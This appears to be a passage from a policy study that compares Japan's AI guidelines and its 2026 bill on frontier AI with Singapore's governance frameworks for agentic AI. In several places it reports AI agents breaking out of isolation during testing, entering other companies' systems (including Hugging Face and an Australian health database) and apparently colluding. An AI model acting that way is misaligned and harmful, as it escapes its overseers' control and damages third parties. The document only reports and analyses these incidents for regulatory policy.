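When MIC's panel began discussing the next edition on 30 October 2026, the secretariat criticised its own text on agents in version 1.2 as basic and unsystematic, according to the newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). It told members this was because the ministries had added the new advice to existing passages on conventional and generative AI. The newspaper added that readers could hardly tell which company was responsible for human approval or minimal permissions. That seems too harsh, since the ministries had put both in the provider's chapter. However, a reader who wants to know how to address a particular danger has to look in three chapters to find what the developer, provider and user should each do.

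As a remedy, the secretariat proposes a table with six groups of safeguards: permissions and misuse, control of autonomous action, the soundness of what an agent learns and remembers, connections to other services and agents, safety, and people's over-reliance on AI. Each row sets separate tasks for the companies that develop, provide and use AI. To deal with abnormal behaviour, for example, the developer builds in a "circuit breaker" that halts the agent, the provider monitors the whole service, and the user decides in advance who will stop the agent and how. When several agents work together, companies should pay more attention to keeping a single set of logs and arranging how to report incidents. The table would also cover the division of responsibility between people and AI, as members of METI's panel had requested in March.

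None of this is settled. The secretariat asked members whether agents should have a separate chapter, whether to cover groups of agents at all, and whether companies would find any of the measures too hard to carry out. The panel will work on the wording in one or two more meetings before the council considers the text in early March 2027.

### How long the agent text took

For agents, the starting date of the text lag is debatable because they reached customers through many products. Candidates include Operator, Claude Code and an early Japanese product from the CyberAgent group's AI Shift. *AIエージェントの実用化に向けた論点の整理* (Matsushita, 2026) dates the AI Shift product to March 2025. The end date is equally debatable because the ministries first mentioned agents, then defined them, and are only now organising the advice.

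| Starting from | To the mention in 1.1 | To the definition and advice in 1.2 | To the planned 2027 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 2 months | 14 months | 26 months |
| AI Shift's agent, March 2025 | under 1 month | 12 months | 24 months |
| Claude Code, May 2025 | already mentioned | 10 months | 22 months |

Fourteen months, from Operator's release to version 1.2, is the fairest single figure, because Operator was a commercial product that acted on a user's behalf and version 1.2 was the first edition with precautions written for such products. An official might prefer to count from March 2025, arguing that the guideline is for companies in Japan, which would give twelve months. The result changes by at most four months depending on which of these three products is chosen, but by two years depending on what counts as a response.

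Drafting took up less than half of the fourteen months between Operator and version 1.2. The ministries spent the first two months finishing version 1.1, and they acknowledged agents in its slides in early March, less than two months after Operator. About six months then passed before MIC's panel took up the next edition, and it took six more to get from the panel's agenda to publication. If agents' time horizon kept doubling every 135 days, the pace ryan_greenblatt measured for early 2025, it grew about ninefold over the fourteen months.

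Government offices may wait even longer for the new passages on agents. The Digital Agency, which writes a separate guideline for the government's own use of generative AI, told the October meeting that it would consider adopting them once the ministries had revised their guidelines.

### Who uses the guideline

MIC has asked companies about the guideline each autumn. *AI事業者ガイドラインに関する事業者アンケートの結果 概要* (2026) reported that 81 percent of respondents knew of it and 46 percent had used it, up from 79 and 40 percent a year earlier (*AI事業者ガイドラインに関する事業者アンケート・ヒアリングの結果 概要*, 2025).

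These figures are high for a voluntary document, but the sample was favourable. The later survey ran from 15 October to 7 November 2025 and drew 120 replies from 112 companies, all members of five associations: the Japan Deep Learning Association, two information technology groups, a telecommunications standards group, and the AI Governance Association. Companies that join an AI governance association are presumably more likely than most to have read the government's guideline on the subject. In 2024 MIC surveyed only three associations, which did not include the AI Governance Association or the telecommunications group. MIC explained in an earlier report of the results (2024) that it chose those three because it already had ties with them and many of their members worked with AI.

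The rise in use from 40 to 46 percent may be due entirely to the change of sample, or to chance. The 2024 survey received only 80 replies, and even if both surveys had drawn random samples, the six-point difference would have a standard error of about seven points. Developers, the companies closest to frontier AI, sent only 10 of the 120 replies.

A company could also count as a user of the guidelines without changing anything it did. MIC asked whether a department had ever used them for AI governance. Companies gave examples such as reading them aloud as a group at the start of a project, mentioning them in training, and consulting them while drafting a policy. Fujitsu turned the ten principles into a deck of karuta, a traditional Japanese card game, to teach AI ethics. Only 9 percent of the companies surveyed in 2024 had used the checklists or worksheets, the part of the annex that comes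 closest to testing what a company does.

A few survey answers describe a response to revisions. One company said it reviews its internal checklist and governance every time a new edition appears. Another reconsiders its rules based on the risks that matter most to it. Neither gave dates or said what it had changed, so it remains unknown how long companies take to adopt revisions. The survey could not have measured this delay for the guidance on agents, because it closed almost five months before the ministries published version 1.2. A larger survey, covering 32 associations as well as local governments, began on 7 October 2026.

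Two cases presented to MIC's panel that month show how hard it is to attribute changes to the guideline. LY Corporation, which runs the messaging service Line and Yahoo Japan, consults the guideline when turning broad policies into company rules, and called it the only one of its kind in Japan. But the company had set up its AI ethics department in October 2023, six months before version 1.0. The link is clearer for the trade association for cloud services. In 2026 it began certifying what providers disclose about generative AI in their products, such as which model they use and whether they train on customers' data. The association said it designed the scheme to put government policy, chiefly the guideline, into practice.

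Companies complain that the guideline is long and abstract, which helps explain why many know of it but few use it. One respondent gave up trying to read it. Another used it only to check for omissions and relied on papers by AI companies for actual tests. For that company, at least, the annex lagged behind what developers were publishing. The ministries have responded with a beginner's handbook and a chatbot, which may make the guideline easier to use but won't update its advice.

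The guideline also binds some companies more than others in practice. One respondent observed that nothing obliges companies to comply, and suggested that the government reward those that do. A supplier had the opposite problem, because some of its customers thought the guideline had to be followed to the letter and were asking it to comply. METI had warned in 2020 about officials enforcing guidelines as though they were law, but in this case the pressure came from customers, who could take their business elsewhere.

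### The AI Basic Plan moved faster

Japan's government can revise a document more quickly when the prime minister sets a deadline. The cabinet adopted the AI Basic Plan, which the AI Act of 2025 requires and which sets out what the government will do about AI, on 23 December 2025. Four days earlier, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had told the responsible minister to expand it by the following summer, saying that AI was changing very fast. According to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), a discussion paper for the revision, five working groups held eighteen meetings between 2 February and 30 March and had produced interim conclusions by April. By comparison, MIC's governance panel met three times during all the work on version 1.2 of the Guidelines.

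The comparison is somewhat unfair to the guideline, because the plan is easier to revise. Takaichi wanted the plan to include investment targets, training and a data strategy, and a government can revise its own intentions without first working out what a software company should do about an agent's permissions. Even so, the plan's schedule suggests that the ministries chose to revise the guideline only once a year. They could have convened their panels in April 2025, when they already knew that companies wanted advice on agents, and saved up to six months.

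The working group on rules and institutions argued for revising everything more readily. It proposed treating some policies as a "perpetual beta", a term for test software that developers release and keep improving, and warned that the pursuit of infallible rules could become a myth in the age of AI. In 2020, Yanagawa had suspected that the same wish to avoid any mistake was slowing Japanese lawmaking. One member wanted the government to keep moving carefully on risks to life, health and human rights, as an exception. The group also wanted the government's AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister leads, to follow new technology and incidents continuously and prompt ministries to re-examine their own rules. Such a prompt in the summer of 2026 could have reached MIC and METI months before their panels were due to meet.

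## Japan's 2026 plan for binding duties on advanced AI

On 27 November 2026, four weeks after MIC's panel began discussing the next edition of the AI Guidelines for Business, another group of government advisers outlined a bill on the most capable AI models. The bill would let the government give orders to companies that offer these models and punish those that disobey. Less than two years earlier, advisers had told the government that it did not need such powers.

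### Why the AI Act had no penalties

The earlier advice came in February 2025 from the AI Strategy Council and a study group beneath it, in an interim report titled *中間とりまとめ* (2025). The advisers accepted that a state can enforce a statute with penalties, but they thought a statute would be slow to draft, because its limits have to be clear, and might hold back the industry it covered. Guidelines can adapt quickly to new technology and do less harm to innovation, though they depend on companies' willingness to act. The advisers expected strict rules to be especially harmful in Japan, where companies take compliance so seriously that they might needlessly delay research and new products. They therefore wanted to reserve legal regulation for problems that companies could not be expected to solve voluntarily.

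The public seemed keener on regulation. The advisers cited a KPMG survey of 17 countries in which 77 percent of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulating. Only 13 percent thought existing rules made it safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

The advisers also drew up a table of fourteen risks and the existing laws that dealt with each. For cyberattacks, they listed the offences of creating a computer virus and gaining unauthorised access. For a generally capable AI escaping human control, they wrote "none". The break-ins of summer 2026 fell between those two rows, because agents entered real systems without any person intending it. The advisers said the government should consider revising the law if new risks appeared that the existing framework could not handle.

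Parliament passed the AI Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office. The law mainly promotes AI, and it imposes "no monetary penalties", according to the subtitle of White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*.

Article 16 sets out the state's powers over companies. The state collects information on how people develop and use AI, and analyses cases in which the use of AI for an improper purpose or in an inappropriate way has infringed people's rights or interests. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take other necessary measures. Article 7 calls on businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy. A company that ignores either article faces no penalty. Under a supplementary clause, the government must review how the Act is working, in light of international trends and changes in society,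 and act if necessary.

The advisers had argued that this might be enough because writing a responsibility into a statute puts some pressure on companies even without a penalty. They also wrote that government inquiries would not work unless companies cooperated, so the law should at least let the government ask for cooperation. Parliament made Article 16 somewhat narrower than they had advised. They wanted the government to investigate serious problems that were likely as well as those that had happened, but the article's wording on case analysis covers only infringements that have occurred.

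The government issued guidelines under Article 13 of the Act to cover what the Act left open. The Cabinet Office's outline presented them as an agile response to AI risks. *Still no fines, still no mandates*, an April 2026 briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, explains that the guidelines neither define what counts as appropriate nor set mandatory standards.

### Thirty days from first meeting to bill outline

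The government first responded to Claude Mythos by planning more cooperation. In June 2026 it released a draft revision of the AI Basic Plan. In the draft, it warned of cyberattacks that exploit AI and promised to work more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers, as Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported. The government gave companies less than a week to comment. The Japan Association of New Economy, an industry federation, objected that this was too little time for officials to learn what industry thought, and asked for about a month. It had made a similar complaint about the Article 13 guidelines.

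Work on the Act itself began in October, when the chief cabinet secretary called for a review of AI law because of the risks from high-performance models, according to *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026). On 26 October, the government's expert panel on AI strategy discussed plans for a working group. The panel also wanted to spread the use of AI. 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026) put generative AI adoption at only 8.9 percent in health and social care and 12.4 percent in transport.

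Four of the working group's seven members had sat on the council or study group behind the 2025 interim report, and the chair, the University of Tokyo law professor Shishido, had given evidence to it. Three of those four had also helped write *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024), a discussion paper by volunteers from a ruling-party project team. It covered moves by Europe, the United States and China to regulate frontier models, and the question of whether Japan needed to do the same. The proposals of November 2026 therefore came largely from people who had helped produce the case for restraint.

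The group first met on 28 October. Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, told members that arguing only over whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) summarised members' remarks, which the minutes record without names. One opinion was that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some places but not in others, and that it might be time to require some disclosures by law. Members also asked whether the state could demand a report when harm was feared but had not yet occurred. Another comment was that Japan's sector laws cover uses of AI but leave the development and testing of models unregulated.

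Prime Minister Takaichi told an international conference on 9 November that Japan would revise the Act and related rules. Two days later the secretariat showed the group a first draft of the duties, and the group heard from six companies. Members considered a fuller draft by circulation on 18 November, and the bill outline followed on 27 November. By comparison, MIC's panel took six months to get from its agenda to the published version 1.2 of the guidelines.

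### One cell out of four

The secretariat sorted AI into four categories by capability and type of risk, and saw a strong need for binding AI law in only one of them.

| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a set level of capability | Binding AI law | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

The specified risks are the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that causes serious disruption. Existing laws and guidelines would still apply if a highly capable model gave biased hiring advice. The duties would fall on companies that provide AI as a service. The secretariat thought criminal and sector laws already dealt with much of what users might do wrong, but no such law covered the providers.

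The group has not yet decided what level of capability would trigger the duties. Its draft of 18 November described AI that could play a core role in causing serious harm, but gave no number. Its papers noted that the EU and California use compute thresholds, which are legal tests based on the number of calculations used to train a model. One member objected that the computation needed to reach a given capability would fall, and wanted to measure capability as well. A company can estimate its computation before training starts, so it can work out early whether it will cross a compute threshold, but the number goes out of date. A capability test follows the danger more closely, but the company learns the result only once it has a model to test.

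The second condition is use in Japan, so a foreign company's service would come under the law if people in Japan used it to a certain extent. The group was reluctant to impose the same duties on companies that merely build someone else's AI into their products, because the original provider is better placed to make the model safe.

These conditions may not cover testing, the stage at which the break-ins of July to September 2026 happened. Some of those tests involved unreleased models. OpenAI would presumably be covered as the provider of ChatGPT, but it is less clear that its duties would extend to a research model running on the company's own computers abroad. On 11 November the secretariat still had to work out how the law should treat research, development and the provision of services.

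### Penalties only for refusal

The draft of 18 November listed five matters for the statute to cover. Companies would have to take measures to ensure safety. They would also have to report serious harm when it occurred and provide other information when the state demanded it. The state could recommend safety measures and then order them. A company that broke the reporting duty or an order would face penalties. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates models, would have a larger role. The government was already planning in December 2025 to expand AISI towards 200 staff, according to Hamamoto's *¥1 Trillion and AI Agents*.

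The group called its penalties "indirect", as Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) reported. Suppose a company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital. The company may well have breached its safety duty, but the amended Act would not punish it for that. The government would demand a report and recommend better safeguards, then order the company to act if it ignored the recommendation. The company would face a penalty only if it withheld the report or defied the order.

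The group chose this approach because it did not want to punish the development or use of AI as such. It wrote that regulating those activities in themselves would be "not appropriate", and that Japan had no need to change its basic policy of promoting AI. A member had suggested emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake. Without powers like these, a company could probably keep a dangerous service running at least until the government had made a recommendation and waited for an answer, a delay that would matter most after a sudden jump in capability.

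The bill outline of 27 November describes the safety duty in more detail. According to a Kyodo report relayed by IT Home's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), companies would have to make their AI refuse questions about topics such as hacking methods and making biological weapons. They would also have to prevent it from unexpectedly entering other companies' servers. Both are goal-based rules, and the second closely matches what went wrong that summer.

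The severity of the penalties remains uncertain. Faisal reported fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders and up to a year in prison for individuals. He also listed on-site inspections, penalties for false reports and the public naming of companies that do not comply. The news agency Jiji Press, in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), and Kyodo confirm that the outline includes penalties, but neither gives an amount. The group's draft nine days earlier did not specify the type of penalty or its maximum. Faisal cites no source for the figures, so they should be treated as provisional.

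If the figures are right, a fine of 100 million yen is low by foreign standards. The group's comparison lists fines of up to $1 million under US state laws such as California's, and up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros in the EU. A company that can afford to train a frontier model could easily pay the Japanese fine. It would probably worry more about one of its managers going to prison or the government publicly naming it.

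### The inquiries that companies did not answer

The most important evidence in the draft of 18 November is a brief remark that companies had in some cases not cooperated with the state's inquiries under Article 16. The government's advisers wrote this within fifteen months of the Act coming fully into force. The interim report of 2025 had made the arrangement depend on such cooperation.

The finding matters for how soon Japan can notice a capability jump, because the developer usually knows of one first. It also suggests that at least some companies will not comply with a statutory duty that carries no penalty.

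However, the group named neither the companies nor the inquiries, so the refusals are hard to weigh. They would strongly support the bill if a frontier developer had refused to explain a break-in, but only weakly if a small app maker had ignored questions about faked photographs, since the bill would not apply to it. Officials who want new powers also have a reason to mention cases where existing powers fell short. Even so, the finding is consistent with the opinion at the October meeting that Article 16 was only partly effective. The government had companies like these in mind from early on. After the meeting of 11 November, Kyodo reported that the aim was to be able to act against malicious companies that refused to consult, according to IT Home's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026).

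### What the companies wanted

Three Japanese companies (NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions) and three foreign ones (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) gave evidence to the group on 11 November. The Cabinet Office withheld the written submissions of OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and of Sakana AI.

Anthropic went furthest in favour of binding rules. It told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient", and supported clear rules and government oversight only for developers of the most advanced models. It proposed that the law require these developers to report serious incidents and submit a risk report every six months. In return, it wanted countries to accept one another's evaluations and reports, so that developers would need to do each only once. It also wanted its voluntary reports under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process to count towards the legal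 duty.

Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties that companies must meet before offering a model. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit the existing system for cyber incidents and to cover cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every company, whatever its size or nationality and whether or not its models could be downloaded.

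SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops language models, wanted the state to request only the information it needed and to avoid overburdening companies with demands for trade secrets. Its main worry was that the rules would bind Japanese companies but not services run from abroad.

All three positions suit the companies that hold them. Anthropic would rather file one report than several, Google would like its smaller rivals to meet the same standards, and SB Intuitions competes with both. They differ most importantly on incidents that do no damage in Japan. Under Google's approach, a company might not have to report a break-in at a foreign firm or an escape that it stopped in time, though reports of such events would give a government warning before damage occurred.

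The group's draft would only partly close this gap. The government could demand information when it feared serious harm, even if none had happened yet. But companies would not have to report on their own initiative until serious harm had occurred, so the government would learn of a near miss only if it knew enough to ask about it.

On other points the draft is close to the companies' requests. The group promised to align its rules with foreign ones, protect trade secrets, avoid duplicate reporting and include foreign providers.

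Members feared that companies would hold back from developing or using AI if they could not tell whether the law covered them, the same chilling effect the 2025 report had predicted. A precise threshold would reduce that fear, but the group has not yet set one. Some members also warned against using AI law for risks that privacy and sector laws could handle.

They were also concerned that if Japan could not enforce the rules abroad, the burden would fall mainly on Japanese companies. The 2025 report had suggested dealing with foreign companies through their Japanese branches or representatives, which could work for Google or Anthropic but not for a company with neither. Enforcement is harder still for models that anyone can download, and members mentioned cases in which nobody knows who the developer is, so the state would have nobody to give an order to.

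### The bill against the guideline

Mythos was public by 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version to its chart. Japan's actual and possible responses, counted from that day, compare as follows.

| Step | Date | Months after 8 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft AI Basic Plan takes Mythos into account | by 20 June 2026 | 1 |
| Working group first meets | 28 October 2026 | 6 |
| Bill outline | 27 November 2026 | 7 |
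| Next edition of the guidelines | planned for late March 2027 | 11 |
| Amended Act in force, at the pace of the 2025 Act | late June 2027 | 13 to 14 |
| Amended Act in force, on the timetable of the 2026 privacy law | as late as spring 2029 | 35 |

The last two rows are projections. The AI Act took full effect just under seven months after the interim report, and the same interval from 27 November 2026 ends in late June 2027. The wait could be longer if the AI bill follows the timetable of Japan's revised privacy law. The cabinet submitted that bill, which introduces fines for repeated serious violations, on 7 April 2026 (Jiji Press, *Japan to Fine Repeat Personal Info Rule Violators*, 2026). Parliament enacted it on 10 July, and it should take effect within two years of promulgation (Jiji Press, *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development*, 2026). Faisal expects the AI bill to go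 to the ordinary session of parliament, which typically opens in mid-January. If the government submitted it at the start of the session, and it took as long to pass as the privacy bill and had the same two-year allowance, companies might not have to comply until spring 2029.

MIC's secretariat showed its panel a draft table of safeguards for agents on 30 October, four weeks before the bill outline came out. The outline came four months before the planned guideline edition, but the outline is only a plan for a bill, while the edition will be a finished text. The guideline will probably also be finished first, by about three months even if the bill moves as fast as the 2025 Act did. The government has therefore not yet shown that it can legislate faster than it can revise a guideline, though it has shown that it can draft a law quickly once it decides to. The working group met 173 days after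 8 May, and the outline followed 30 days later.

### Whether soft law failed

The 2025 advisers had said that guidelines would no longer be enough when companies could not be expected to solve the problem voluntarily. The working group has in effect decided that the most capable models now meet that test for a few grave risks, and Anthropic, which the duties would bind, agrees that voluntary effort is insufficient. For those models and risks, soft law has failed by the government's own standard. The group left the other three cells to existing laws and guidelines, so it evidently does not think soft law has failed in general.

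A defender of agile governance could reply that the system is working as intended. Parliament wrote a review clause into the Act, and the government is using it now that circumstances have changed. METI's model always allowed for binding rules, and the proposed penalties resemble the sanctions METI outlined in 2022, with heavy fines only for companies that refused to cooperate.

The resemblance also weakens that defence. The 2025 Act omitted the penalties for refusal in METI's design, so Japan was running agile governance without one of its components. The bill would add those penalties but not METI's other safeguard, strict liability for accidents, which is not among the group's five items.

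Whether the government acted quickly depends on when companies refused to cooperate, and the group gave no dates. If the refusals came after the summer's break-ins, officials moved from a failed inquiry to a bill outline within a few months. If they came before Mythos, the government already knew that Article 16 was not working and did not act until more dangerous models arrived.

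## Singapore's model governance frameworks

Since 2019, Singapore has published voluntary guidelines called model governance frameworks. It has no general AI statute like Japan's AI Act. Singapore usually writes a new framework when a new kind of AI emerges, whereas Japan keeps revising a single guideline.

### A framework for each kind of system

The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Singapore's privacy regulator, published the first framework in January 2019. PDPC invited companies to try the recommended measures and comment by 30 June, according to its *A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Public Consultation* (2019). A second edition followed a year later, accompanied by a self-assessment guide and a collection of company examples, according to PDPC's *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available* (2020). Later frameworks came from the Infocomm Media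 Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media.

| Framework | Published | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model AI Governance Framework, first edition | 23 January 2019 | Conventional AI |
| Second edition | 21 January 2020 | Conventional AI |
| Framework for generative AI | May 2024 | Models that produce text, images and other content |
| Framework for agentic AI, version 1.0 | 22 January 2026 | AI agents |
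| Version 1.5 | 20 May 2026, updated 5 June | AI agents |

With separate frameworks, officials can start writing at any time without reopening a text that others have already agreed on. The advice on agents is also in one place, whereas Japan's ministries spread theirs over three chapters. But the method isn't always faster, since Singapore's generative AI framework came out eighteen months after ChatGPT, about a month later than Japan's version 1.0.

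Singapore's guidance is also spread across a growing number of documents. The agentic framework builds on the 2020 edition, so a bank that wants to use an agent has to read both, along with the generative AI framework, the cyber agency's guidelines on securing AI and the central bank's guidelines on AI risk. Singapore Business Review's *IMDA launches infocard standard for AI chatbot transparency* (2026) reported that IMDA added guidelines in July 2026 on what chatbot providers should tell consumers. Japan merged its three sets of guidelines in 2024 because companies had to read all of them.

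### The four steps for deploying an agent

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy AI agents they have built or bought. Compliance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). The example below shows how a shop that wants an agent to handle refunds might follow IMDA's four steps.

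1. **Assess and limit the risks.** The shop considers how much damage the agent could do and how likely a mistake is. An agent that makes payments can do more harm than one that summarises meetings, and an agent that plans its own work is less predictable than one that follows a fixed procedure. The shop then gives the agent only the tools and data it needs. IMDA prefers limits built into the software to instructions in a prompt, because an agent with no access to the payroll can't be tricked into changing it. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department, and no more authority than the person it acts for.
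2. **Keep people accountable.** Managers decide who is responsible for the agent, and which actions need a person's approval. These should include high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, such as a refund far above the normal amount. People who approve hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them, so version 1.5 recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond.
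3. **Test and monitor.** Before launch, the shop checks that the agent completes its tasks correctly, obeys company policy and uses its tools properly. It then introduces the agent gradually and keeps watching it.
4. **Prepare the users.** Staff should know what the agent can do, what data it sees and what they themselves are responsible for. They should also keep the skills to do the work without it.

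One of IMDA's case studies shows the first two steps in practice. Dayos, a Singapore software company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check it. Its agent handles 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 percent, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

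Much of this is more specific than Japan's ten principles, which makes it more useful to an engineer but also means it needs updating more often. Within four months, IMDA had to update its passage on protocols, the standard ways agents communicate with tools and each other.

### Twelve months from Operator

*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), dates version 1.0 of the framework to 22 January 2026. The text lag is twelve months from OpenAI's release of Operator in January 2025, compared with fourteen months for Japan.

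Singapore's other documents on agents came out over a longer period:

| Document | Date | Months after Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber agency's discussion paper on securing agents | October 2025 | 9 |
| Agentic framework, version 1.0 | 22 January 2026 | 12 |
| Agentic framework, version 1.5 | 20 May 2026 | 16 |
| Cyber agency's addendum on securing agents | 17 June 2026 | 17 |
| Starter kit for testing agents | 14 October 2026 | 21 |
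| Possible further guidance for banks and insurers | after consultation in 2027 | at least 24 |

Singapore's officials had therefore acknowledged AI agents by October 2025. Japan's ministries had done so in March 2025 but took longer to produce advice, publishing it only two months after Singapore.

The May update is better evidence that the framework can be revised quickly. IMDA collected feedback from more than 60 companies and published version 1.5 just under four months after version 1.0. The new version added a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that became popular around the time version 1.0 came out and had few security controls at launch. IMDA advised companies not to use OpenClaw unmodified for critical work, and not to install it on computers holding sensitive data.

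Version 1.5 also added a passage on groups of agents, a subject that Japan has put off until at least March 2027. IMDA warned that agents working together may misunderstand each other, pursue conflicting goals or appear to collude without being told to. Testing each agent separately may not reveal how the group will behave. Two months after the warning, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

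The warning was timely, but the framework probably could not have prevented the attack. IMDA's example of collusion was pricing software that settles on higher prices, which is very different from agents breaking into a system together. One of its remedies was to run agents in self-contained environments, but OpenAI's agents were already supposed to be isolated. The framework was also meant for companies deploying agents, whereas OpenAI was testing its own.

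### Turning goals into tests

IMDA launched AI Verify in 2022 to help companies check whether their AI meets principles such as fairness. It combines software tests with a checklist based on eleven principles. For example, the software tests fairness by comparing a model's error rates for different groups of people, and robustness by altering the input slightly and measuring how much worse the model performs. Principles such as accountability have no numerical test, so the company answers questions about its procedures and keeps documents as evidence. AI Verify then produces a report of the results but does not set a pass mark.

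The original software tested models that classify or predict, so it was of little use for chatbots. IMDA later produced a starter kit for testing applications built on large language models. When the government launched the agentic framework in January 2026, it said IMDA was developing similar guidelines for agents. These came out on 14 October, so for almost nine months companies had a recommendation to test their agents but no official method for doing so.

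The new kit has four steps, which include identifying risks, designing tests and analysing the results, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*. Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026) reported that the kit covers the tools an agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made. These checks matter because an agent can give the right answer after reading files it was not supposed to open. On the same day, IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). Accreditation could make the results more credible, since companies have mostly assessed themselves until now.

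### Who has taken part

In January 2020 the government announced that fifteen global companies had adopted the first framework, according to a copy of the press release in CUJO AI's *Singapore and World Economic Forum Driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020). Companies that tried AI Verify or commented on it around its launch included Google, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines and the bank DBS. Version 1.5 of the agentic framework lists case studies from fourteen companies, partnerships and agencies, including Google, Tencent, Workday and the bank OCBC.

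This shows that well-known companies are willing to help and that people who run agents have commented on the text, but not that the frameworks changed what anyone does. IMDA asked for examples of responsible deployment, so a company with a bad experience had little reason to contribute. Some of the practices probably predate the framework or have other causes. For instance, OCBC's private bank has an agent draft reports on where customers' wealth came from and requires staff to approve them. The bank's existing duties on money laundering would give it good reason to do that.

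There is no good evidence of uptake beyond these examples. None of the published cases shows a company changing its conduct because a new version appeared, and Singapore does not seem to have run a survey like MIC's in Japan. How long companies take to adopt a new version is therefore unknown.

The financial sector will at least have a deadline of 7 October 2027, when AI guidelines for all financial institutions take effect. The central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, issued them on 7 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The authority plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on AI agents would be useful, as Tan reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

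### The response to Mythos

Singapore reacted much faster to models that can hack. On 15 April, the Cyber Security Agency (CSA) published its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), which warned that such models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a weakness and build an attack from months to hours. The agency had seen no sign of misuse but told organisations to fix serious flaws in internet-facing systems, require a second proof of identity from administrators and disconnect poorly protected test systems. The advisory appeared 23 days before METR added Mythos to its chart on 8 May, the date used above to time Japan's response.

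The agency could move that quickly partly because its advice was mostly standard security practice. The advisory was also non-binding. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explained that the agency was encouraging organisations to compare their defences with the recommended measures.

The next steps applied to owners of critical infrastructure, such as power, water, banking and hospitals. In May the Commissioner of Cybersecurity sent them an open letter about frontier AI, according to a summary by CSA (2026). On 29 July the agency issued a new version of its legally binding Cybersecurity Code of Practice. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Updates on Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure* (2026) lists the duties under the code. Board members must train every year and receive threat briefings every six months. Owners must limit access to connected systems, divide their networks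 so that an intruder cannot move freely, and help the agency install threat-detection systems.

Singapore's binding code appeared less than three months after 8 May, while Japan took almost seven months to produce the outline of a bill. Singapore could issue the code under its 2018 Cybersecurity Act without going back to parliament, much as Tang had described in Taiwan.

Mythos was only part of the reason for the code, however. A state-sponsored espionage group had attacked Singapore's four main telecoms companies, an intrusion detected in July 2025. *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyber threats* (Lee, 2026) traces the detection tool to that attack. The government had also announced one of the main requirements, a top-level security certificate, in March 2026, before the advisory on frontier AI. The previous version of the code dated from 2022,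 and the agency was already revising its rules when the new models made the work more urgent. It would therefore need more than three months if it started from nothing.

Compliance will take much longer than drafting. Owners have until 29 July 2027 to meet most of the new duties and until the end of 2027 to obtain the certificate. The regulatory lag from 8 May 2026 could reach almost fifteen months for most duties and almost twenty for the certificate. If the length of tasks AI can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about seventeenfold by the first deadline.

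### The developers outside the framework

The government describes its approach as practical and balanced, with guardrails that leave "space for innovation". IMDA argues that best practice is changing too fast for a fixed text, so it calls the framework a living document and gathers examples from companies as they learn. Officials also point out that guidelines are only one layer of protection. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health database, members of parliament asked in October 2026 how Singapore would cope with such agents. In *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026), Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, answered that rules on risk management and incident reporting already applied and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them.

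There are good reasons to concentrate on the companies that deploy AI. They decide what an agent can access, and a badly configured agent can do damage even if the model is safe. They are also within reach of Singapore's courts. The main objection is that they don't decide how capable the model is, how its developer tests it or when it comes out. Companies in the United States and China make most of those decisions.

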